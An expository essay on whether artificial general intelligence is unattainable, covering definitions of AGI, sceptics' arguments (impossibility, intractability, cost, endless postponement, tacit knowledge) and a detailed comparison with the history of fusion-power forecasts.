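# Is artificial general intelligence unattainable? The sceptics' arguments and the comparison with fusion power

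## What is claimed when AGI is called unattainable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Unlike narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess, an AGI would move between jobs as a person does. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a discussion of automated warfare, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002. Several companies now name AGI as their goal.

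Critics who call AGI unattainable make several different claims. Some mean that no machine could have general intelligence. Others mean that it would cost too much, or that its expected date will keep slipping, as people joke about fusion power. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not affect another.

Suppose a company builds a system that does every office job, from bookkeeping and contract law to customer complaints and management, as well as the people who hold those jobs now, but has no usable hands and cannot repair a leaking pipe. Whether it is an AGI depends on the definition, and which sceptics it would prove wrong depends on exactly what they claimed.

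### Definitions of AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to have "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Psychologists have sorted human mental abilities into broad groups by analysing a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten of these groups, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure mental abilities, not the quality of a system's physical machinery.

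The office system would score at or near 100%. A few of the tests, such as keeping a musical beat, have little to do with office work, but doing every desk job requires memory, reading and reasoning. The system may even exceed the definition's requirements, because office workers have to work unprompted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions of this kind do not settle whether answering well when prompted is enough.

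Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large AI models run on modest hardware, uses the word differently. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that an AGI must do everything people can do, including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. This would require robots or other machines that do economically meaningful work in the physical world. By this standard, the office system is not an AGI, however good it is at law or accounting.

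Dettmers's view has some historical support. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at an internet-connected computer. The office system fits this last definition almost exactly.

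But Dettmers also holds that most unsolved problems in robotics are not worth solving, and gives sewing sleeves onto T-shirts as an example. If he is right, failing to solve them should not disqualify a machine under his standard, which requires only economically meaningful work. Pipe repair is a better test case, since people pay plumbers well and each leak is a little different.

Other definitions fall in between. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", so whether the office system qualifies depends on how much of that work is done at desks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the competing definitions partly by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. On a learning definition, whether the office system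 could learn plumbing if it were given robotic hands matters more than its inability to repair a pipe today.

The office system was still hypothetical in December 2026, but large parts of it existed. Given a goal, AI agents wrote code, ran it and corrected their mistakes for hours or days without help. Dettmers (2026) wrote in *dlab Open Source Week* that agents had cut a year of research work to weeks, sometimes days. In one trial, his agent chose a fresh problem in bioinformatics, a field he knew little about. Within two hours it had tested the best heuristic method in the literature and found faults in the data that researchers in the area rely on. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI suggested AGI had arrived or was imminent when it released its Astra model in September 2026. After using Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it did only what he could do himself,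 but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

### Four senses of "unattainable"

AGI is impossible in principle if no machine could ever have it, whatever the budget or hardware. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith take this position in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They call AGI "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because they think minds belong to a class of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. A single machine with AGI would refute their claim, but they could not prove it by pointing to any number of failed machines. They concede this, writing that flaws in today's benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis.

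They also deny that high benchmark scores count against them, since a benchmark is a fixed sample and the world keeps changing. But their thesis could still be tested before anyone builds an AGI. They expect machines to fail on tests whose material developers keep out of training, renew constantly and protect from gaming, so years of success on such tests would be strong evidence that they are wrong.

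The office system would be stronger still. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that for mathematical reasons nobody can program a machine to master human dialogue in full generality, and a system that settles complaints, negotiates contracts and runs meetings has come very close to mastering it. The broken pipe would not save their argument, because, as Rapaport (2024) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, their book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They could appeal to the practical, unconscious kind of intelligence that they say grounds the cognitive kind and for which they say no training data could exist, but they would then have to explain how a machine without it did all the cognitive work.

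A weaker claim is that AGI is intractable. A problem is intractable when a solution exists in principle but every method of finding it needs resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem. If each extra yes-or-no fact about a situation doubles the work, 300 such facts take about 10<sup>90</sup> steps, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe, and faster computers would make little difference.

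The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are the main proponents of this view. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they and their colleagues accept that human cognition may well be a form of computation, but deny that this means engineers can build it. They offer a formal proof that creating systems with "human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable, and conclude that whatever companies produce in the short run will be "at best decoys".

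Since the claim rests on a theorem, one way to challenge it is to find a gap in the proof or in the step from the proof to real engineering. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) takes this approach. The theorem concerns a precisely defined task: given samples of situations and what people do in them, find a program of limited length that picks a fitting behaviour more often than chance by a non-negligible margin. Critics can dispute whether training a real AI system is an instance of that task, with nothing extra to make it easier.

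A working machine could not contradict the mathematics, which concerns how the work grows as situations get larger, but it could show that the mathematics does not describe what engineers did. The phrase "-like or -level" covers two different claims. Human-level performance means doing a task as well as people do it, whatever goes on inside the system, while human-like intelligence means working, or understanding, in the way a person does. The office system would show human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks, which would refute the claim that such performance is out of reach. It would not show that the system thinks like a person, and van Rooij and Guest could go on calling it a decoy. Radboud University's *Research based on artificial intelligence models will never be an adequate substitute* reports that in 2026 they were still warning psychologists against using AI models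 in place of human thought in their research. The intractability claim is therefore much easier to refute when it is about performance than when it is about likeness, though the claim about likeness is also less alarming for the companies.

AGI might also be physically or economically infeasible, meaning that no theorem forbids it but energy, materials or money would run out first. Dettmers holds this view. He argues that steady gains in AI now need exponentially growing resources, while chips no longer improve enough to compensate. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling, the practice of improving models by adding computing power and data, had perhaps one or two years left. This timeframe makes his claim the easiest of these to check. Large gains from scaling after 2027 would count against it, as would a steady fall in the cost of a given level of ability.

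The office system's effect on this claim would depend first on its price. If it costs less than the salaries it replaces, it shows that human-level cognitive work is affordable. If it costs far more, it refutes Landgrebe and Smith but leaves the economic objection standing. Dettmers's conclusion would survive even a cheap office system, because his definition of AGI includes physical work such as plumbing. Only a machine that does a plumber's job at roughly a plumber's price would overturn it.

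In the last sense, "unattainable" means that AGI is always postponed. The New Zealand technology journalist Bill Bennett came close to this claim a year before ChatGPT appeared. In *The AGI hype train is running out of steam*, Bennett (2021) listed AGI with fusion and the true driverless car as things that would not happen soon, whatever the hype. That is a claim about the near future, and it becomes a claim about permanent postponement only if it stays true every time someone repeats it. Dettmers describes the same pattern among people who expect AGI soon when he says that people in the San Francisco Bay Area always say it is a few years away.

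Records of old forecasts can test this by showing whether the horizon, meaning the years between the day of a forecast and the date it names, is shrinking. If forecasters in 2010 say 2030 and forecasters in 2020 say 2040, the horizon has stayed at twenty years, which supports the sceptic. If those in 2020 say 2032, the horizon has shrunk to twelve years and AGI is getting closer, even though the date has slipped. The comparison only works if both groups mean the same thing by AGI. Once the office system is on sale, anyone who defines AGI as a machine that matches people at cognitive work will say it has arrived, while anyone who shares Dettmers's definition will see another delay. A long run of missed dates is also weak evidence that AGI is unattainable in the other three senses, because many possible things arrive late too.

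### Three claims that are easy to confuse with these

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, often appears in lists of AGI sceptics, but his main complaint is about methods. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and they favour systems that build an internal model of the world and use it to plan. They do call it infeasible to build a system that is good at every computable task, but people fail that standard too, so it has no bearing on whether a machine can match people. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint in 2025 when he said that the technology then being built "is not sufficient to get there". The New York Times article that quoted him, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, added that the missing idea could arrive tomorrow.

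Whether the office system disproves a claim about present methods depends on how the system works inside. LeCun was wrong if its makers built it by enlarging language models, but if they built it around world models, he was right even though AGI was attainable.

It is easy to slip from a claim about present methods to a claim in principle. An argument that language models will fall short supports "never" only with a further premise about every method that anyone might yet invent, and that premise is far harder to defend. Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith lack it. They write in their book that complex systems fit no "known type of mathematical model" and that nobody can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". Rapaport objects that this shows only that AGI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. He adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary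 anyway, because a machine needs only to act about as well as people do, and people make mistakes.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics able to model complex systems as wholes. This extends their claim to future methods, but it is an opinion, and Rapaport had asked for a proof. They also grant that simulating a brain in principle is compatible with their position, which is that the models needed for it are unobtainable "in-practice". Their thesis therefore fits somewhat awkwardly under the heading of impossibility in principle. It belongs there because they say "no machine will ever", and its strength depends on their reasons for ruling out all future machines.

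The claim that machines cannot be conscious is separate from the claim that AGI is unattainable, even when the same people make both. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that machines will never have a will or consciousness. Someone could accept that and still expect a machine to do every job in the office. Goldfeder and colleagues set the question of consciousness aside because it offers engineers no test that a system could fail. *The AI Race*, a survey sceptical of current neural networks, treats consciousness as optional for AGI for much the same reason. The office system's performance would not settle whether it was conscious, because it could do the same work with or without an inner life.

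Some people say the term AGI is meaningless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "not a super-useful term" in August 2025, as Lockwood recalls in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026). Definitions do diverge widely, so the complaint has some force, but it cannot support the view that AGI is unattainable. If the word has no meaning, the sentence "AGI will never happen" has none either. A claim can avoid this problem by describing a machine instead, such as one that does every office job or one that can also repair a pipe, because engineers either can or cannot build it.

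## The comparison with fusion power

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and releases energy. It powers the stars, and since the early 1950s physicists have tried to control it in a reactor that could generate electricity. According to an old joke, fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. People who expect AGI to be postponed for ever often apply the joke to it.

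Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, applies the fusion comparison to AGI in a single sentence and supports it by quoting an IEEE Spectrum article on the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. The same passage mentions that AGI timelines "have compressed", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI's arrival date keeps receding.

The World of Weird Things essay *how do you build the everything machine?* compares AGI unfavourably with fusion. Fusion happens in every star, and engineers know what stops them from copying it. Computer scientists have many competing definitions of AGI, so the essay likens their work to the quest in Slavic folk tales in which the hero must go who knows where and fetch who knows what.

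A more careful argument appeared online in 2021. According to this argument, scientists fully understood the physics of fusion and agreed on a blueprint that would work, and an international consortium had tens of billions of dollars to build it. The author also argued that AGI had no agreed theory, that most experts expected existing designs to fail at any scale, and that project budgets were only in the tens of millions. The conclusion was that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further off.

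In 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield made a harsher comparison, likening the gap between current computers and human-level AI to the gap between current space flight and faster-than-light travel.

Chambers's claim is about dates, while the other three are about how much engineers know and how far they have to go. Those three could be right even if the forecast dates never changed.

### Horizon and slippage

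Whether the horizon of a forecast (the wait it predicts) shrinks depends on slippage, the speed at which the forecast date moves:

s = (change in the forecast date) / (years elapsed between the two forecasts)

Suppose that in 2000 engineers expect a machine in 2030. If in 2010 they expect it in 2040, the date has slipped ten years in ten years, so s, the slip per year, is 1. This matches the joke that the machine is always 30 years away. If in 2010 they still expect it in 2030, s = 0. If they now expect it in 2025, the date has moved five years earlier and s = −0.5.

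The horizon changes by s − 1 years for every year that passes. A project with a slippage of 0.5 is running late, but its expected completion still gets half a year closer every year. If s is 1, completion stops getting closer, and if s is above 1, it recedes.

The plasma physicist Peter Turchi thinks the joke is too kind to fusion. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls that briefings a decade into the research put a reactor another decade away. After two decades the predicted wait was two decades, and after three it was three. The first forecast therefore put the reactor in year 20 of the research, and the second put it in year 40. The predicted date moved 20 years while 10 went by, so s = 2, and each year of work added a year to the wait.

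Turchi was summing up 60 years of briefings from memory. The written forecasts are more mixed.

### What happened to fusion's dates

*Fusion history beyond the fiascos* quotes a 1955 prediction by the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva, that someone would find a way to control fusion "within the next two decades". At the next conference, in 1958, a questioner asked how long it would take now, and according to Modern Power Systems, Bhabha answered that it would take twenty minus two years. Taken literally, this moved his date from 1975 to 1976, one year later after three years had passed, which is a slippage of one third. His forecast was wrong even though it had barely changed, so low slippage does not guarantee that a date is accurate.

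*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion takes place, proved much harder to hold in a magnetic field than physicists had hoped. This led the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to declassify their research in 1958.

The best-known American forecast came in the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan described five levels of effort, called Logics, and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor, a power station that industry could copy.

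| Logic | Effort | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars | Demonstration reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | not given | perhaps never |
| II | Moderate growth | $16.2 billion | early 21st century |
| III | Aggressive | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| IV | Accelerated | $14.8 billion | early to mid-1990s |
| V | Maximum effective effort | $20.1 billion | around 1990 |

Going faster hardly raised the total cost until the last step, but it required far more money each year. Congress endorsed a similar goal in 1980, in an act that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the government never carried it out. The energy crisis was ending, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) explained that the year-2000 goal had guided the programme until a few years earlier but that the matter was now less urgent.

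For 1990, Logic III required $746 million and Logic II $613 million, both in 1978 dollars. Dean gives the actual magnetic fusion budget for that year as $318 million. Prices had roughly doubled since 1978, so this was worth about $160 million in 1978 dollars, about a fifth of what Logic III needed and a quarter of what Logic II needed. That left the programme with Logic I, the pace at which the planners had warned that "a practical fusion power system might never be built".

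In 1990 a government advisory committee set a new target of 2025 for the demonstration plant. The 1976 plan had set 1998, so the target had slipped 27 years in 14 years, which gives s ≈ 1.9 and agrees with Turchi's recollection. The committee's date depended on the budget nearly doubling by 1996, but Congress cut it instead. The programme then stopped setting target dates.

Listing the 1976 plan among fusion's broken promises is therefore a little unfair. The plan set out what could be done with a certain amount of funding, and nobody provided it. Dean, who makes this argument, has an interest in it because he chaired the team that drew up the plan. But the budget figures are clear enough, and they mean that nobody ever tested the plan's forecast of 1998.

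Funding does not explain all of fusion's delays, however. The US government paid for the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California that crushes pellets of fusion fuel, because it helps to maintain nuclear weapons. Dean reported in 2004 that the goal was to ignite a pellet around 2010, but this did not happen until 2022. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is also funded, and Becker (2025), in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, reports that equipment problems have delayed its completion to around 2034. A power station based on its results could not open before the 2050s.

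### What happened to fusion itself

Fusion experiments kept improving even as the predicted dates for a power station were pushed back. Fusion fuel has to be hot and dense enough, and hold its heat for long enough. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains the Lawson criterion, which relates the fuel's density n, temperature T and confinement time τ to the fusion gain Q. Q is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy put into the fuel to start and sustain the reaction, so the two are equal at Q = 1. The product of n, T and τ, called the triple product, lets physicists compare very different machines on one scale.

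Fusion did well on this kind of measure. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists announced much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber. Dean writes that over the next two decades larger tokamaks improved confinement by a factor of millions. By the mid-1990s machines in the United States and England had each produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power, for a few seconds, under conditions close to Q = 1. Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, put the tokamak within a factor of 20 of what a power reactor needs.

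NIF passed Q = 1 on 5 December 2022. *Igniting the future*, from the Polish plasma research institute IFPiLM, reports that the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15, for a gain of 1.54. A shot in July 2023 reached about 1.9. The record is a gain of 4.13, set on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules produced 8.6, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF. In February 2026 NIF's director reported that growing damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton 2026, in *National Ignition Facility Update*).

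These gains are calculated using only the energy that reaches the target. Becker notes that the lasers draw roughly 100 times as much energy from the grid as they deliver, so the record shot returned about 4% of the electricity it used. A power station built this way would also need to fire its lasers about once a second for years.

Private companies are now trying to go faster. The industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026). One of the largest companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, announced another $1 billion in August 2026. This was the industry's largest round since the company's own $1.8 billion in 2021, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026). The company is building a compact tokamak called SPARC, which in 2025 it expected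 to finish in 2026. In August 2026 its chief executive called the machine "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's own blog, Shankland (2026) expects SPARC to be the second machine to pass Q = 1.

Another company, Helion, announced in 2021 that it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024, but did not do so. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028, and according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) it still plans to. Helion has not postponed that date so far, but a company may not announce a delay until the deadline arrives.

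Even a successful SPARC would be some way from being a power station. Becker reports that it will run for no more than about 30 seconds at a time, because more heat would overwhelm its magnets. It also lacks a blanket, a layer that absorbs neutrons from the reaction and turns their energy into usable heat. Nobody has built a full-scale blanket. The plasma physicist Daniel Jassby told Becker that in 75 years nobody had produced any electric power from fusion, net or otherwise.

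### Lidsky's objection

In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had worked on fusion for about 20 years, published the article "The Trouble with Fusion". He accepted that the fusion programme might well succeed scientifically, but argued that utilities would have no reason to buy the resulting reactors.

Lidsky's argument began with the fuel, deuterium and tritium. These two heavy forms of hydrogen are by far the easiest nuclei to fuse, but the reaction releases very energetic neutrons, which damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. The plasma needs a blanket, a shield and magnets around it, each with a minimum thickness, so the machine has to be large. He calculated that, for the same rate of heat transfer, its inner wall would face ten times the neutron flux that the fuel in an ordinary nuclear reactor does. He expected such a reactor to be complicated, expensive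 and prone to breaking down, and wrote that "even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it."

Stacey, a fusion researcher at Georgia Tech, answered Lidsky point by point. He argued that better plasma control and new materials might shrink the radius of the inner wall from Lidsky's three metres to about one, and that new alloys would survive the neutrons for longer. He also pointed out that jet airliners work despite being complicated. These are reasonable replies to the engineering objections, but Stacey's own price forecast supported much of Lidsky's argument. He projected that in the middle of the 21st century fusion electricity would cost about 25% more than coal, 50% more than advanced fission and twice as much as natural gas. Those figures left out any carbon tax, which would help fusion compete, but a buyer would need a reason of that kind to choose it.

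An essay in Inference makes the same point: "If necessity is the mother of invention, controlled fusion is an orphan." Electricity from a fusion reactor is the same as electricity from a gas turbine, so fusion has to compete with every existing source of electricity.

An AGI could fail in Lidsky's way if it cost more than the people it replaced or made too many mistakes to trust. That would be a version of the economic objection to AGI, and it would not mean that nobody could build one.

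### Whether fusion's failures carry over to AGI

The argument from fusion power has two premises. The first is that forecasts of AGI have repeatedly failed, as forecasts of fusion power did. The second is that the fusion forecasts failed for reasons that also apply to AI. The conclusion is that today's AGI forecasts will fail too.

The first premise is true but limited. AI researchers have missed many of their predicted dates, but their more recent predictions have tended to move nearer, whereas those for fusion moved further away between 1976 and 1990. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the causes of the missed dates need to be separated.

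A shortage of money held fusion back for decades, whereas AI has, if anything, too much. World of Weird Things, which considers the pursuit of AI a folly, complains that investors have put "a few trillion" into it. That is more than a hundred times what private fusion companies have raised since 2021. AI would be more like fusion if its funding ran out, which World of Weird Things thinks might happen.

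Slow experiments held fusion back too. Turchi points out that people once told the same 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He thinks it succeeded because engineers could quickly build a thruster, test it and build a better one. A fusion experiment can take a decade to build, and Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that a new machine then needs another 10 to 15 years to get close to its best performance. AI is much more like electric propulsion in this respect, because developers train and release new models several times a year.

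Fusion power cannot earn anything from customers until a reactor produces surplus electricity, and until then it depends on governments and patient investors. A reactor with a gain of 0.9 has no electricity to sell, and neither does one with a gain of 4 if its lasers waste nearly all their power. An AI system that can do a third of an accountant's work, by contrast, is already worth paying for. Companies have been selling such partial systems for years, and the income helps to pay for the next ones. This is probably the most important difference between the two fields, since the existence of paying customers also weakens the AI version of Lidsky's objection.

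Two causes of fusion's missed forecasts may well apply to AGI. One is that physicists in the 1950s did not know how badly plasma would behave until they tried to confine it. AI researchers could meet a similar obstacle, perhaps in getting systems to learn from experience over months or to handle objects, and nobody can rule it out in advance. The other cause is the optimism of people with something to sell. Turchi suspects that forecasts for any immature technology owe more to enthusiasm than to facts. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was also chairman of the board of Helion, a fusion company, and one of its main investors in 2025. In 2022 he said that by 2024 Helion would "resolve all questions needed to design a mass-producible fusion generator". That forecast is a reason to treat his AGI dates with some suspicion.

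So the second premise is about half right, and it supports only a weaker conclusion. Fusion's history is a good reason to distrust dates from people raising money, and to expect a long gap between a first demonstration and a reliable product. But it gives no reason to think that AGI will always remain the same number of years away. Even if today's forecasts are wrong, they could be off by only five years.

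### Stars, brains and blueprints

The comparison can also rest on how well engineers understand what they are trying to build. Here fusion has some real advantages.

Fusion has little advantage over artificial general intelligence in existence proofs. World of Weird Things emphasises that fusion happens all the time in stars, but the human brain is also a physical object, and it shows that matter can be arranged to reason, learn and plan across every kind of task. Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel fails for this reason. Nobody has ever seen anything travel faster than light, and relativity appears to forbid it, while billions of people have general intelligence. His analogy vividly conveys that the gap is large, but it cannot show that the gap is impossible to cross.

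An existence proof doesn't show that engineers can reproduce nature's method. The sun confines its plasma with the gravity of 300,000 Earths, which no reactor can copy, and a brain may likewise depend on something that a computer cannot reproduce, as Landgrebe and Smith believe it does. AGI also has no equivalent of the hydrogen bomb, which showed in the 1950s that people could get net energy from fusion, though not in a form that could supply electricity. Rarity in nature, however, is a poor guide to how hard something is to build. Engineers find microchips easier to make than stars, although nature has made billions of stars and no microchips. So even though intelligence, as far as anyone knows, has arisen only on Earth, it isn't necessarily harder to make than a star.

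Fusion research clearly has the stronger theory. Physicists can use the Lawson criterion to estimate roughly how far a given plasma is from breakeven, but AI researchers have no equation for estimating how far a given model is from AGI. This makes AGI forecasts less certain, but it is not a reason to think they predict AGI too early. Fusion researchers' forecasts were wrong by decades despite a good theory, and without one, AI researchers could find that AGI arrives either earlier or later than they expect.

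Fusion also has a goal that instruments can measure, whereas AGI has no agreed test. When NIF passed Q = 1, there was little dispute about the result. But "net energy" can mean more energy than reached the fuel, more than the facility drew from the grid, or enough to sell at a profit, and fusion experiments have so far achieved only the first.

Only part of the 2021 argument still holds. Its claim that there is no agreed theory of general intelligence was correct and remains so. The supposed consensus that existing designs would fail at any scale does not exist now. LeCun and Frosst still think that language models alone will not be enough, while OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close. The premise about budgets in the tens of millions is now plainly false. It was doubtful even in 2021, because it compared the cost of single AI projects with the cost of the whole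 of ITER and left out the field's spending on hardware.

The author also overstated how settled fusion was. Physicists know the laws that govern it, but Tammy Ma, one of NIF's lead scientists, told Becker that "the science of fusion is not solved", since even NIF does not get ignition on every shot. A sound blueprint is also not enough to get something built, as the planners of 1976 discovered. Nazi Germany planned a railway with rails three metres apart to link the cities of Europe, and nobody built it even though it needed no new science.

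The 2021 argument was too pessimistic about fusion on one point. Its estimate of the chance of achieving "positive energy" by 2035 was below 50%, but NIF achieved it in 2022, if only the energy delivered to the target is counted as input.

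## The argument that human know-how cannot be put into a machine

Engineers have no blueprint for general intelligence, and some philosophers think nobody could write one. People can do many things they cannot explain, such as keeping a bicycle upright or telling a real apology from a false one. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled action but cannot fully put into words or rules. If human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, and computers need everything spelled out, then AGI looks impossible.

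### Dreyfus's case against rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus brought this argument into AI research with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report examined work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, most of which had begun with quick successes and then stalled. The programs of the time followed explicit instructions for handling symbols, and Dreyfus thought people succeeded at these tasks in a different way.

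One of Dreyfus's examples was a chess player who described a move aloud for researchers. The player first noticed an undefended rook, and only then worked through possible moves one at a time, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Players examine fewer than 100 positions per move, so this one could hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus argued that a program could only count out, while a player also keeps the rest of the board at the edge of awareness, where it makes some areas look promising or dangerous.

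Translation raised a similar problem. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen," from an imagined story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. Readers know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program would need to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and it would need other facts for other sentences. Bar-Hillel thought the number of such facts was in effect infinite. Dreyfus added that even a finite list would be too long to search.

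The hardest part is knowing which facts matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past races, but sometimes the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss something a person would catch. Programmers could add rules for deciding which facts are relevant, but the program would then need more rules for when to apply those, and so on without end.

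In 1965 Dreyfus traced the field's confidence to a single assumption, that all thinking breaks down into separate, definite operations. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) divided this into four:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works by something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information.
- The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be formalised, even if people do not store it that way.
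- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent.

Dreyfus held that AI needed at least one of these assumptions to be true, and that researchers treated them as axioms when they were only hypotheses. As an alternative, he proposed in the book that behaviour can be orderly without following rules, because people have bodies and needs that make some things matter to them. As The New York Review of Books noted, he rejected the idea that complex thinking is just more of what simple programs already do.

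### Three later versions

Ragnar Fjelland of the University of Bergen updated the argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*. Fjelland (2020) accepts that systems trained on large amounts of data do impressive work in narrow fields, but argues that AGI is impossible in principle because computers "are not in the world". Fjelland also argues that causes are central to human thinking, against the claim by some enthusiasts that enough data would let science do without causal theories. A system trained only on records of barometers falling before storms cannot determine whether holding the needle still would prevent the storm. People learn such things partly by changing things and watching what happens.

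This objection has lost some force since 2020. An AI agent that corrects its own code after a failed run does more than observe. It changes something in its environment, though a small one, and sees the result.

Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) focuses on abduction, or inference to an explanation. Someone who finds a wet kitchen floor might guess that a pipe has burst, then drop the guess on seeing the dog's upturned bowl. Deduction does not produce such a guess, and Larson doubts that finding patterns in data does either. He concludes that "with our current knowledge of AI" nobody can program or train a machine to make the inferences that general intelligence needs, and that success at narrow tasks brings general intelligence no closer.

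Because Larson limits his claim to current knowledge, it is, like LeCun's complaint, about present methods, in this case those of 2021. His examples of what those methods could not achieve included reading a newspaper and holding a basic conversation, and language models now do both. These models were trained on what looks like a very narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text, so success on narrow tasks may lead further than he allowed.

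Sammons (2026), a more recent sceptic, compares AI in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* to a basketball player who dribbles better than anyone alive but cannot shoot or pass. He also mentions that he recently fixed his car, despite knowing nothing about mechanics, by taking photographs and asking an AI for help. The repair is a counterexample to Larson's argument, because working out a fault from its signs is the kind of inference that Larson had in mind.

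The computer scientist Peter Denning relies most directly on tacit knowledge. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, blames the computing pioneer Alan Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning misses:

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and with our surroundings
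- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning's main evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down what everybody knows. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but Denning says these still did not give programs enough common sense to be experts. He attributes this to what he calls the representation problem: a computer can work only on what has a physical encoding, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode.

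Cyc is good evidence that writing common sense down by hand does not work. It is much weaker evidence that machines cannot be given common sense at all, because Lenat's team tried only one way of doing it.

### From "cannot be written down" to "cannot be learned"

The four authors differ in emphasis, but they share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
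2. Nobody can write tacit knowledge down as facts and rules.
3. A machine can have only the knowledge that somebody has written down for it as facts and rules.
4. Therefore no machine can have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two are plausible. But the claim that machines depend on written knowledge, though a fair description of most AI programs in 1965, does not describe neural networks.

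A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the right answer is usually the next piece of a real text. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can do the task even though nobody has given it a rule for doing so, and its makers usually cannot work out such a rule from the weights.

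The computer does follow exact rules while it does this, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Dreyfus explained why that matters with the example of a chemical solution, which obeys equations as it settles into equilibrium but does not get there by solving them. Part of his case was about feasibility from the start. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, and objected only that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long.

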